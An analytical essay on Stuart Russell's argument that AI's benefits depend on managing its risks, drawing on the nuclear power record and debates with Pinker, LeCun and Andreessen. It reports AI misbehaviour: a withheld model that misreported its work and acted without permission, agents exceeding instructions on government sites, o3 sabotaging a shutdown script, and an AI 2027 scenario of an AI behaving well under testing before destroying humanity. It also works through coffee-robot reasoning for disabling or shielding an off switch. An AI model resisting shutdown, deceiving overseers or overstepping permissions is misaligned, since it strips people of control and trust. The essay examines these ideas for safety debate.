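# Stuart Russell's reply to "What about the benefits of AI?"

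## The objection and Russell's answer

Computer scientists since Alan Turing in 1951 have warned that machines more capable than people might take control. A common reply, the benefits objection, is that those who issue such warnings forget what AI will do for health, safety and prosperity, or that they oppose the technology itself. Stuart Russell has been answering this objection since at least 2016. He thinks people will not have the benefits of AI unless they deal with its risks.

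Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He and Peter Norvig wrote the leading textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that by 2013 he had come to see the question of what happens if AI research succeeds as possibly the most important one facing humanity.

### Etzioni and Zuckerberg

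Russell usually quotes two people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote a 2016 article disputing that superintelligence (AI that makes better decisions than people across nearly all real-world tasks) is a threat. He complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI" and gave fewer medical errors and fewer car accidents as examples.

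Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, went further in July 2017 while answering viewers' questions in a live broadcast. He said that if you argue against AI, "you're arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents", and against better diagnosis for the sick (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*).

Etzioni accuses people who worry about AI of leaving something out, while Zuckerberg accuses them of opposing AI and therefore everything good it could do. Zuckerberg was also more careful than Russell's quotation suggests. In the longer version of his remarks printed by the World Economic Forum (2017), he concedes just before the famous lines that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it. He objected to those who want to slow the work down.

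### The standard model and the control problem

Russell's answer is based on his analysis of how engineers build AI. In what he calls the standard model, they give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the actions that best achieve it. For example, they give a chess program the goal of winning and a route planner a destination. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

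Problems arise when a very capable machine has an objective that leaves something out. One example from the book is curing cancer, which came up again when Russell debated the psychologist Steven Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). The goal is uncontroversial, but a powerful enough machine with no other goal might give everyone tumours and use the whole population as experimental subjects, since nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

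Adding more goals helps less than one might expect. Russell told Pinker that however many goals the designers write down, together they amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will have gaps. Lists of human values leave out the colour of the sky because nobody has had to bargain over it, yet people would mind a great deal if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A strong optimiser will typically push unlisted things to extremes wherever doing so achieves a little more of what is on the list.

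Such a machine would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even if it had no wish to live, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. This is why there is a control problem, which Russell defines in his book as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us".

### The argument, step by step

*Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in October 2019, is based on a chapter of the book and gives Russell's answer in a few lines. He begins with the charge of being "against AI", which he finds bizarre, and asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". The comparison answers an accusation about motives, because pointing out a possible failure doesn't show whether someone wants the technology. It doesn't show that the person is right about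 the failure, and some people who cite the risks of AI do want to stop it.

Next, Russell says that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a reason to develop it and there would be no danger of its ever reaching human level. The benefits are therefore a cause of the risk. Anyone who takes the danger seriously has already assumed that somebody expects a great deal from AI, which counts against Etzioni's charge that they neglect the benefits. But the expectation of gain is enough to drive the research, even if the public doesn't share in the gain. A company or an army might develop a system that benefits its owner and hardly anyone else. This part of the argument doesn't settle how much good AI will do or whether anyone ought to develop it.

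Russell then claims that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits". This is a prediction about the world, and his answer depends mostly on it. One could accept everything he has said so far and still think that AI would cure many diseases before anything went wrong, or that nothing would go wrong.

Russell's evidence is nuclear power, whose growth slowed sharply after its accidents. This example doesn't fully support his claim that there will be no benefits at all, because reactors went on producing electricity. In the conversation with Pinker, he partly addressed this by naming two ways to lose the benefits: people will reject the technology, or "we won't even have a choice to reject it". Rejection would cause a partial and perhaps reversible loss, like that of nuclear power. Only a loss of control could take away all the benefits, so the full claim depends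 on showing that control is a real and unsolved problem.

The claim is also only that the benefits require managing the risks. Russell agrees that this may not be enough to secure them. In *If We Succeed* he supposes that researchers have solved the technical problems, and he still sees ways for things to go badly. Somebody might remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system anyway, or people might grow feeble as machines take over the running of their civilisation. He warns separately that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology.

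### Is it whataboutery?

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell sorts bad responses to AI risk into denial, deflection and oversimplified instant solutions. He defines deflection as accepting that the problems are real but arguing that nobody should try to solve them. He puts the benefits objection under deflection, in a subsection called "Whataboutery". He got the word from a British politician's adviser, who told him that whatever the speech was about, someone in the audience would ask about the plight of the Palestinians.

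The *Spectrum* article drops the word "deflection". It places the same two quotations directly after the accusation that worriers are Luddites, in a list that Russell introduces as "various forms of denial". So he seems not to have settled whether the objection is deflection or denial. It is probably deflection in Zuckerberg's case and denial in Etzioni's. Zuckerberg granted that builders must take care, so "deflection" fairly describes what he did next, whereas Etzioni was disputing the threat itself.

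The word "whataboutery" is a little unfair to both questions. Asking about the Palestinians changes the subject, but asking what AI could do for patients does not, at least when the discussion is about whether to build AI more slowly. The term fits when someone uses the benefits to shut down talk of the risks, but not when someone compares the two.

Russell had answered Etzioni once before. In November 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which called the benefits objection "nonsense". They compared it to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they had failed to consider cheap electricity. They added that the objection did not fit its target, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects a magnificent future if people succeed in controlling AI. This earlier reply included the point about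 motives but not the dependence claim. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom and did not return to the benefits.

### Russell's own estimate of the benefits

Russell claims larger benefits for AI than the people he is answering do. He told Pinker that fewer medical errors and safer cars are all very nice, but "a tiny, tiny footnote" to what AI could do. He envisions "everything as a service", which he illustrates with a trip to Australia. In his September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he says the journey in 1800 would have cost a billion dollars, taken ten years and probably killed the traveller. By 2020 it cost a thousand dollars and took a day. He suggests that general-purpose AI could bring the same fall in cost to building hospitals, teaching children or training surgeons, because skilled human labour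 is what makes them expensive.

*If We Succeed* puts a number on this. Suppose AI raised everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States. World GDP would go from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, almost a tenfold rise. Russell then asks what the extra income would be worth today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. For a stream that starts at once and never ends, one divides the yearly gain by the rate:

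(750 − 76) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 13,500 trillion dollars, or $13.5 quadrillion.

If the change took twenty years to phase in, the figure would drop to $6.8 quadrillion. The calculation requires no new inventions, only that machines apply existing ones better and more widely. Russell sets politics and economics aside when he describes the result, so the figure is more an estimate of what is at stake than a forecast.

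Russell also argues that because sums like these are far larger than present investment in AI, momentum will grow as the goal gets closer. This adds a monetary estimate to the earlier point that the benefits of AI cause the risk.

### Restatements, and a darker view of the danger

Russell has kept the same basic argument as the technology has changed. In May 2023 he told CNN (2023) that general-purpose AI could bring much better health care and education. He said in the same interview that nobody could say whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, were safe, because nobody understood how they worked.

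In July 2024 Russell gave a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), at a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI. He said the phrase "making AI safe" is a trap because it treats AI as something that arrives from elsewhere, like an alien spaceship, for safety researchers to tame afterwards. He wants the whole field to make safe AI from the start, out of parts whose behaviour engineers can analyse, as they do with aircraft.

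Russell also changed his diagnosis in the talk, saying that language models do not optimise a fixed objective in the way the standard model describes. Developers train them to imitate people, who pursue goals, so the models probably pick up human goals and pursue them for themselves, which he thinks is worse. The *Spectrum* article's complaint about fixed objectives therefore no longer applies to the systems that most people now mean by AI, and his case about them needs this further argument about imitation.

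Russell also suggested a way to give his old opponents the benefits they wanted, which was to confine an AI to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical proof or calculation. He thought such a system would be fairly easy to prove safe and still enormously valuable, enough to give "all the Zuckerbergs of the world" their safer cars and better medicine "without going off the cliff".

Russell's account of the danger has changed more than his account of the benefits. In 2019 he expected superintelligence in perhaps eighty years, an estimate that the economist Robin Hanson highlighted in *Russell's Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias. In 2020 he told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and he expected people to respond with strong restrictions or by working out how to make the machines provably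 safe. Two years later he wrote that the standard model makes machines taking control "almost inevitable". The two statements are compatible because the 2020 forecast assumed that people would change course.

Russell is now less confident in that assumption. In the newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (December 2025), he described the head of an AI company who privately regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best available outcome, because nothing less would bring regulation. Without regulation, Russell added, "we're heading towards a much bigger disaster", by which he meant the end of humanity. He said the executive is worried too, but that company heads who try to slow down or leave the race will "just get replaced".

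By February 2026 Russell was calling on governments to step in. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reported his warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction. At a summit in New Delhi the same week, he said governments should "pull the brakes", according to Market Realist. At another event in the city, NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reported, he asked for something more like ordinary safety regulation that would set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

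Zuckerberg's complaint in 2017 was about people who want to slow AI down, and by early 2026 that description fitted Russell reasonably well, though it does not mean he is against AI. His condition, he said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), is that companies must prove that their systems are safe and that people benefit from them. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. The title of a February conversation, Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), sums up his position. In October 2026, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that he had criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of development. He preferred compulsory state certification of models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft.

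### Control without perfect alignment

InternetUA summarised an interview that Russell gave to the technology publication *The Information*. OpenAI had just decided not to release a model, planned as GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concern that its goals did not match human interests. Russell was not surprised. He said that perfectly aligned machines, which know exactly what people want, are an unattainable goal, and that he regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014. If the benefits of AI depend on control and perfect alignment is impossible, it might seem that there will be no benefits.

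Russell never meant control in that sense. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) already reported his argument that designers cannot include and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat. He proposes that engineers stop trying and instead build machines whose task is to serve what people want, and which remain uncertain what that is. Such a machine treats commands, choices and protests as evidence about a goal it can only estimate. In the formal version, called the assistance game, a person knows their own preferences, and the machine does not know them but has the job of satisfying them.

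The uncertainty is what keeps the off switch working. Imagine that a machine is considering some action and gives it a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected worth is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner switches it off in the bad case, the expected worth is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. More generally, where *U* is the unknown worth of the action and switching off counts as zero,

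E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so a machine that cares only about the owner's interests never loses by leaving the switch alone. A machine that was certain of *U* would gain nothing from asking. The sum also assumes an owner who knows what they want and presses the button at the right moment, and real people are not always like that.

"Solving control" means building machines that accept correction while they are still partly wrong about their users. This is less demanding than perfect alignment but still difficult, because people act against their own preferences, they disagree with one another, and their preferences change, sometimes because of what the machine does. In an August 2026 profile, Air Mail credited Russell with a "relatively straightforward" change of approach, but he had told Pinker in 2020 that he was not optimistic that it would be easy or straightforward.

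Even learning a simple preference can go wrong. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), retells a case from the book in which a machine gets excellent evidence that someone values paper clips at 80 cents, but the person actually values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will teach the machine this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it learns nothing it can apply to the next day.

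In his 2024 talk, Russell described a program that solves assistance games in Minecraft, where it works out what a player is trying to build and helps. He said nobody could yet throw away ChatGPT and buy a program like this instead.

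## Do unmanaged risks cancel the benefits?

Russell told Pinker that the benefits of AI could be lost through public rejection or loss of control. These two risks need different kinds of evidence. History can give some idea of what is lost when people reject a technology, but the case for the danger of losing control has to rest on argument, because nobody has yet lost control of the world to a machine.

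### The nuclear record

Russell cites nuclear power as a precedent for rejecting a technology. In the *Spectrum* article, he lists the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. He adds that Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990 and that Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland had announced plans to follow. His main figure is that the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl.

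The figure is accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency counted about 318 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide at the end of 1990 and 375 at the end of 2010, a gain of a little under 3 gigawatts a year. Capacity had grown by more than 22 gigawatts a year in the first half of the 1980s, and by closer to 30 just before Chernobyl. However, Russell's comparison skips 1986 to 1990, when builders finished reactors they had already started and capacity grew by roughly another 70 gigawatts, more than in the following twenty years.

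Russell overstated the point when he told Pinker that Chernobyl had "literally decimated" the nuclear industry, meaning reduced it by a factor of ten or more. Only the industry's growth fell that much. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report 441 working reactors in 30 countries.

It is also doubtful how much of the slowdown the accidents caused. A reactor can take ten years from order to operation, so the plants that opened in 1985 mostly reflect decisions from the mid-1970s. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before any of the three accidents, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) says Chernobyl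 ended nuclear construction in the United States, but by 1986 utilities there had placed no new orders for eight years.

Cost and public fear are hard to separate, though. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who add requirements when a plant is half built. The price of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years. Public opposition to nuclear power probably accounts for some of the extra cost in democracies.

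Several governments have since reconsidered. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. The same year, Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back, and the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban on new reactors. But Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 as planned, and Spain had not dropped its phase-out plan by the end of 2025. So a country can reverse its rejection of a technology, but Italy took 35 years to get as far as a bill.

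### The accident or the reaction

Pinker agrees that the world lost a great deal by not building more reactors, but he blames fear of nuclear power. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he points out that Three Mile Island killed no one and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. Chernobyl, he says, killed a fraction of the number of people who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He thinks the catastrophe is that other countries did not build reactors on the scale that France did. He makes a similar argument about genetically modified crops, which he thinks governments overregulated or banned because of worst-case fears.

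His comparison depends on how deaths are counted. The Spectator Australia says Chernobyl killed at most 500 people, whereas the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Coal is worse even by the higher estimate. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 US National Research Council study, which estimated that replacing the country's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year.

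The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) is angrier about it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He calls fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and complains that "bad ideas" effectively outlawed it. He considers the worst of these to be the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He thinks its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, but it grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, where clean air was a main concern. He expects the same attitude to do the same damage to AI.

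Makarin and colleagues have tried to measure what the world lost. They first extended the trend in plant construction from before Chernobyl and compared it with what countries actually built, which left a gap of 389 plants. They then used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how much each plant reduces air pollution, and converted the cleaner air into longer lives. As Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports, the answer was more than 800,000 years of life per plant. Over 38 years that comes to

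389 plants × about 817,000 life years ≈ 318 million life years,

of which the United States lost 141 million and Britain 33 million.

The economists warn against taking their total literally, since they could not put a value on the meltdowns that the unbuilt plants might have had. Extending the construction trend past 1986 also probably counts plants as lost to Chernobyl that nobody was going to build. Almost half of the loss is American, and American construction before 1986 came from earlier orders, after new orders had already stopped.

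Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha made a narrower estimate in a 2022 study that Makarin and colleagues cite. They estimated that burning more fossil fuel to replace the German reactors closed after Fukushima cost society three to eight billion euros a year. This involves less guesswork because the reactors already existed, so they didn't have to assume how many Germany would have built.

People also lose less by rejecting a technology if they can get the same benefit another way. The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied to Andreessen that annual additions of solar power had reached around 400 gigawatts, almost as much as all the nuclear capacity in the world. But it is hard to think of another technology that would provide the benefits Russell has in mind for AI, which come from making skilled work of every kind almost free.

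Russell and Pinker agree that accidents led people to give up something valuable, but they disagree about whether to blame the accidents or the reaction to them. If Pinker is right that the public overreacts, that is also a reason to take Russell's advice. When a minor accident can turn people against a useful technology for decades, its supporters should be willing to spend a lot to prevent one.

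The harder problem for Russell is that warnings might cause the rejection even without an accident. Pinker describes this danger as the "stigmatization and abandonment of helpful technologies". If Pinker is right, a scientist who spends years telling the public that AI could end humanity is helping to cause a rejection that he also fears.

Some evidence comes from nuclear power. According to Makarin and colleagues, the American fossil fuel industry had lobbied against reactors since the 1950s, but its campaign donations were correlated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after Chernobyl. After the accident, newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also began to print more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. An earlier paper, *The Political Economic Effect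 of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. These are correlations, but they suggest that a well-funded campaign achieved fairly little before Chernobyl.

Russell compares the refusal to discuss how AI might fail to the behaviour of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which went on insisting that nothing bad was happening. The comparison is a good defence of warnings that engineers can act on. After the accident, engineers studied and upgraded all the reactors of the same design, so at least some of the flaws were fixable. The emergency response and clean-up took more than 500,000 people and about $68 billion, and the nuclear industry might have been better off if someone had forced those upgrades through in 1985. The comparison is a weaker defence of telling the general public about human extinction,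 because most people can do little with the information except worry or vote.

Rejecting nuclear power didn't make the remaining reactors safer, either. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates to meet demand, and that such plants have more accidents.

### Losing the choice

The nuclear record cannot support Russell's other possibility, loss of control, because a reactor does not resist being shut down. After each of the three accidents, voters and governments could still decide what to do next, and Soviet crews had enclosed the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl by the end of 1986.

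Russell bases his argument about loss of control on how engineers build AI. Losing control would require a machine that plans better than people do across most of the real world, has different goals from theirs, and can stop them from switching it off. If someone built such a machine, people would lose the future benefits of AI along with nearly everything else, and could not reverse the loss later.

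The lack of a precedent doesn't refute Russell. In the *Spectrum* article he rightly mocks the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have, since the machines he is worried about do not exist yet. But nobody can estimate the danger by counting past cases, as one can with reactor accidents, so how likely one thinks it is depends on how convincing one finds each step of his argument.

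One way of losing the benefits could also prevent the other. In 2020 Russell expected early warnings to lead to strong restrictions, so rejecting AI, at least for a while, could avert a loss of control. His use of Chernobyl has changed accordingly. He cited it to Pinker as an example of how carelessness deprives people of the benefits. In December 2025 he passed on the AI executive's remark that a disaster of that kind might finally bring regulation.

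### What imperfect AI has already delivered

Taken literally, "no benefits" is false of today's AI. More than a billion people use it, even though the methods for aligning it are imperfect. Its benefits include the two that Zuckerberg named, better medical diagnosis and safer driving. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reported in 2025, radiologists with help from AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than those without it, with 44 per cent less work reading scans. Waymo's researchers reported the same year that its driverless taxis had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

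Russell probably means more capable systems than these. The *Spectrum* article is about superintelligence, and shortly before the claim he writes of the danger of "ever achieving human-level AI". When he praised the benefits to Pinker, he was talking about the long run. The claim is much easier to defend if it means that people won't get the benefits of superintelligence unless they can control it. Even then, "no lasting benefits" would be more accurate, since a patient whom AI helped to cure in 2025 has already benefited, whatever happens later.

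Read this way, however, the claim is no longer a direct reply to Zuckerberg. He was talking about cars and diagnosis, and people are getting those without having solved the control problem. Russell could instead reply that a system that reads mammograms is far too limited to take over anything. If narrow systems can supply the benefits Zuckerberg cares about, those benefits are no reason to build a general system that might escape control.

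The computer scientist Joanna Bryson uses nuclear technology to make a more modest argument, that the benefits of AI do not reduce its risks. She does not need to claim that the risks cancel the benefits. She writes that governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons no matter how much clean electricity the world got from perfectly safe reactors. In the same way, good uses of AI do not make up for bad ones such as political repression. This is enough to answer anyone who brings up the benefits to end a discussion of the risks, and it applies to present systems as well as future ones.

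### The model OpenAI withheld

Recent AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, fit Russell's claim better than mammogram readers do. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

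The safety problem delayed a benefit but did not destroy it. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's figures for a test of long professional tasks, on which the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

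The company stopped the release itself, so this was also neither public rejection nor a loss of control. A less careful company might have gone ahead, and its customers would have had a more capable model that sometimes misled them. Still, the case supports Russell in one way, because it shows that the more people want to delegate to AI, the more its usefulness depends on its safety. GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it could work unsupervised, and an agent that misreports its own work is not much use for that, since somebody has to check everything it does.

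OpenAI also lost development time. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that OpenAI halted training in July after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and again in September after its own agents exceeded their instructions on government websites. OpenAI said in a statement that it expected to have to pause again.

### Public opinion

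Most Americans say in polls that AI is moving too fast. Condon reported that by late September 2026, lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. These calls followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the public's worry comes from the incidents and how much from the warnings.

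So far this unease looks unlike the rejection of nuclear power. A nuclear plant needs a site, a licence and billions of dollars before it produces anything, so its opponents have many chances to stop it. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot, even someone who tells pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Rejection would more likely come from governments than from customers. It might also be limited to some countries, as it was with nuclear power, which slowed mainly in democracies. President Trump has cited competition with China as his reason for refusing to slow down. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and was going to stay there.

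## Does control need solving, or does ordinary engineering supply it?

Losing control of AI would mean losing its future benefits, but this supports Russell's dependence claim only if control is hard to keep. Several of his critics think it isn't, and expect people to stay in charge of AI much as they do with cars and aircraft, because engineers test what they build and nobody wants to sell a product that kills its customers.

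### Safety culture and "just AI"

Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replies in the *Spectrum* article that a working safety culture "consists precisely of people pointing to possible failure modes" so that engineers can address them. Pinker therefore can't cite that culture as a reason to stop pointing out how AI might fail.

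This defends the practice of warning, but Pinker could accept it and still think this particular warning is silly. That is roughly his position in the Future of Life Institute conversation. He says nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, since cars also have brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argues that a machine that gave people tumours to cure cancer would be stupid, and that no sane engineer would put it in charge of the world's infrastructure without testing it. He also says that AI that avoids idiotic side effects is "just AI". Here he is using Russell's own remark against him, that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down because that is what building bridges means.

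Pinker and Russell disagree partly about what "intelligent" means. Pinker won't call a machine intelligent if it ignores everything except its goal. Russell means the ability to choose actions that achieve an objective, whatever the objective is. He complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish, which removes the problem by definition but doesn't explain how to build such a machine. The bridge remark has the same weakness. Bridges stay up because engineers have a good theory of loads and materials, which they learned partly from bridges that collapsed. Russell complains that AI developers have no comparable theory.

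Russell repeated that any number of goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, with gaps in it. Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and that no system has zero risk. He is right about the stories, but extra goals only make the gaps smaller, and the damage the remaining gaps could do depends on how powerful the machine is. Russell later suggested that if Pinker thought it was easy to specify the right objective, he could write it out in his next paper and let other people look for ways it would fail, but Pinker didn't take up the offer.

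Russell was also doubtful about testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the division circuitry. (Russell said the fault was in multiplication, but the mistake doesn't affect his argument.) Intel later estimated that the chip would get about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so the tests could easily have missed it. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit did what its designers intended would have exposed the error. Russell said even such a proof would not be enough for a powerful AI, because what matters is how the machine and the world behave together. Testers would have to simulate the entire world and every way the machine might use it.

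Pinker's best reply was that this complexity limits the machine too. If people can't predict everything an AI might do, an AI can't predict everything people might do, and it can learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow. Russell agreed that some of the powers people imagine for superintelligence are nonsense, but he didn't think a machine would need them to do global harm. His example came from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to a profit-maximising AI system that has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker explained the industry's success more simply, saying that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation is probably more accurate as history, but it is also quite close to Russell's point, since the industry's objective leaves out damage that nobody pays for.

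Pinker conceded that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community", and he agreed that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace. He wanted developers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. But he didn't accept that the extinction scenarios resembled real engineering failures, or that the word "existential" helped anyone think about safety.

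His position in 2026 is much the same. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paper clips. The letter's subtitle does describe the dangers of AI as real. In November he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers seem to have solved alignment, provides cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and then exterminates humanity because people have become an impediment.

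This scenario may be far-fetched, but Pinker's 2020 argument is weaker against it than against the paper clip scenario, in which people give a machine one vague goal and forget to test it. Here the machine behaves well for as long as people are checking, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

### Goals without life

Pinker also thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The two go together in humans because natural selection made us compete for food and mates, but nobody has to build a machine that way. His iPhone, for example, does nothing to protect itself from damage. Even living things don't always put their own survival first, since a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

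Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Scientific American*. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), they argue that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. The essay started an argument on Facebook between LeCun, Russell and several other researchers, which a reader copied out as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

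Russell replied there with a very small example. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is some probability *p* that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone,
- 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing is the better plan whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a million. The calculation doesn't depend on hatred, ambition or fear of death. The same calculation also explains Pinker's examples. An iPhone doesn't plan, so it has no reason to protect itself, and a bee's survival matters only as far as it serves the colony. LeCun is right that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, and this is consistent with Russell's point.

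Zador objected that in real life people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them. LeCun said that engineers would add a safeguard to the objective, just as they put brakes in cars. If the robot loses *c* for pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot will press the button only if *c* is smaller than *p*, so a large penalty solves the problem of the button.

But Zador also mentioned that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The penalty for pressing the button doesn't cover this. The robot would get its full reward without hurting anyone, and nobody could ever switch it off. Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Engineers could add a penalty for force fields, and then another for each new method of protection, or they could try to forbid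 all interference with the switch, but then they would have to define interference.

Andreessen goes further than Pinker or LeCun. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, he says that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. He describes it as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill everyone a "category error".

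Russell's argument needs only a machine that chooses actions according to how well they achieve an objective, and engineers have been building those for decades. His coffee robot fits this description without being alive, and a chess program can beat a person whether or not it really wants to win.

Andreessen has a better point when he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. Part of Russell's argument is testable. If capable systems that pursue goals tend to interfere with being switched off, researchers should be able to observe this. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when they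 made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. They thought confusing instructions were a better explanation than a drive for self-preservation.

Russell has also suggested what a danger zone might look like, though not in reply to Andreessen. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he asked for a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

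Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would escape human control. This weakens the case for worrying, but it equally weakens Andreessen's assurance that people will stay in control. He also questions the motives of people who warn about AI, some of whom he says are "paid to be doomers", but their motives have no bearing on the coffee robot argument. Andreessen's firm, a16z, still promotes the essay's argument, and in January 2026 it reissued its interview about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

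### Facebook and click-through

LeCun said he understood the coffee argument perfectly well, but he thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

Russell told Pinker about an exchange he had with LeCun on this question. LeCun had said that one would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it on a global scale. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. LeCun said Facebook had given that up years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective.

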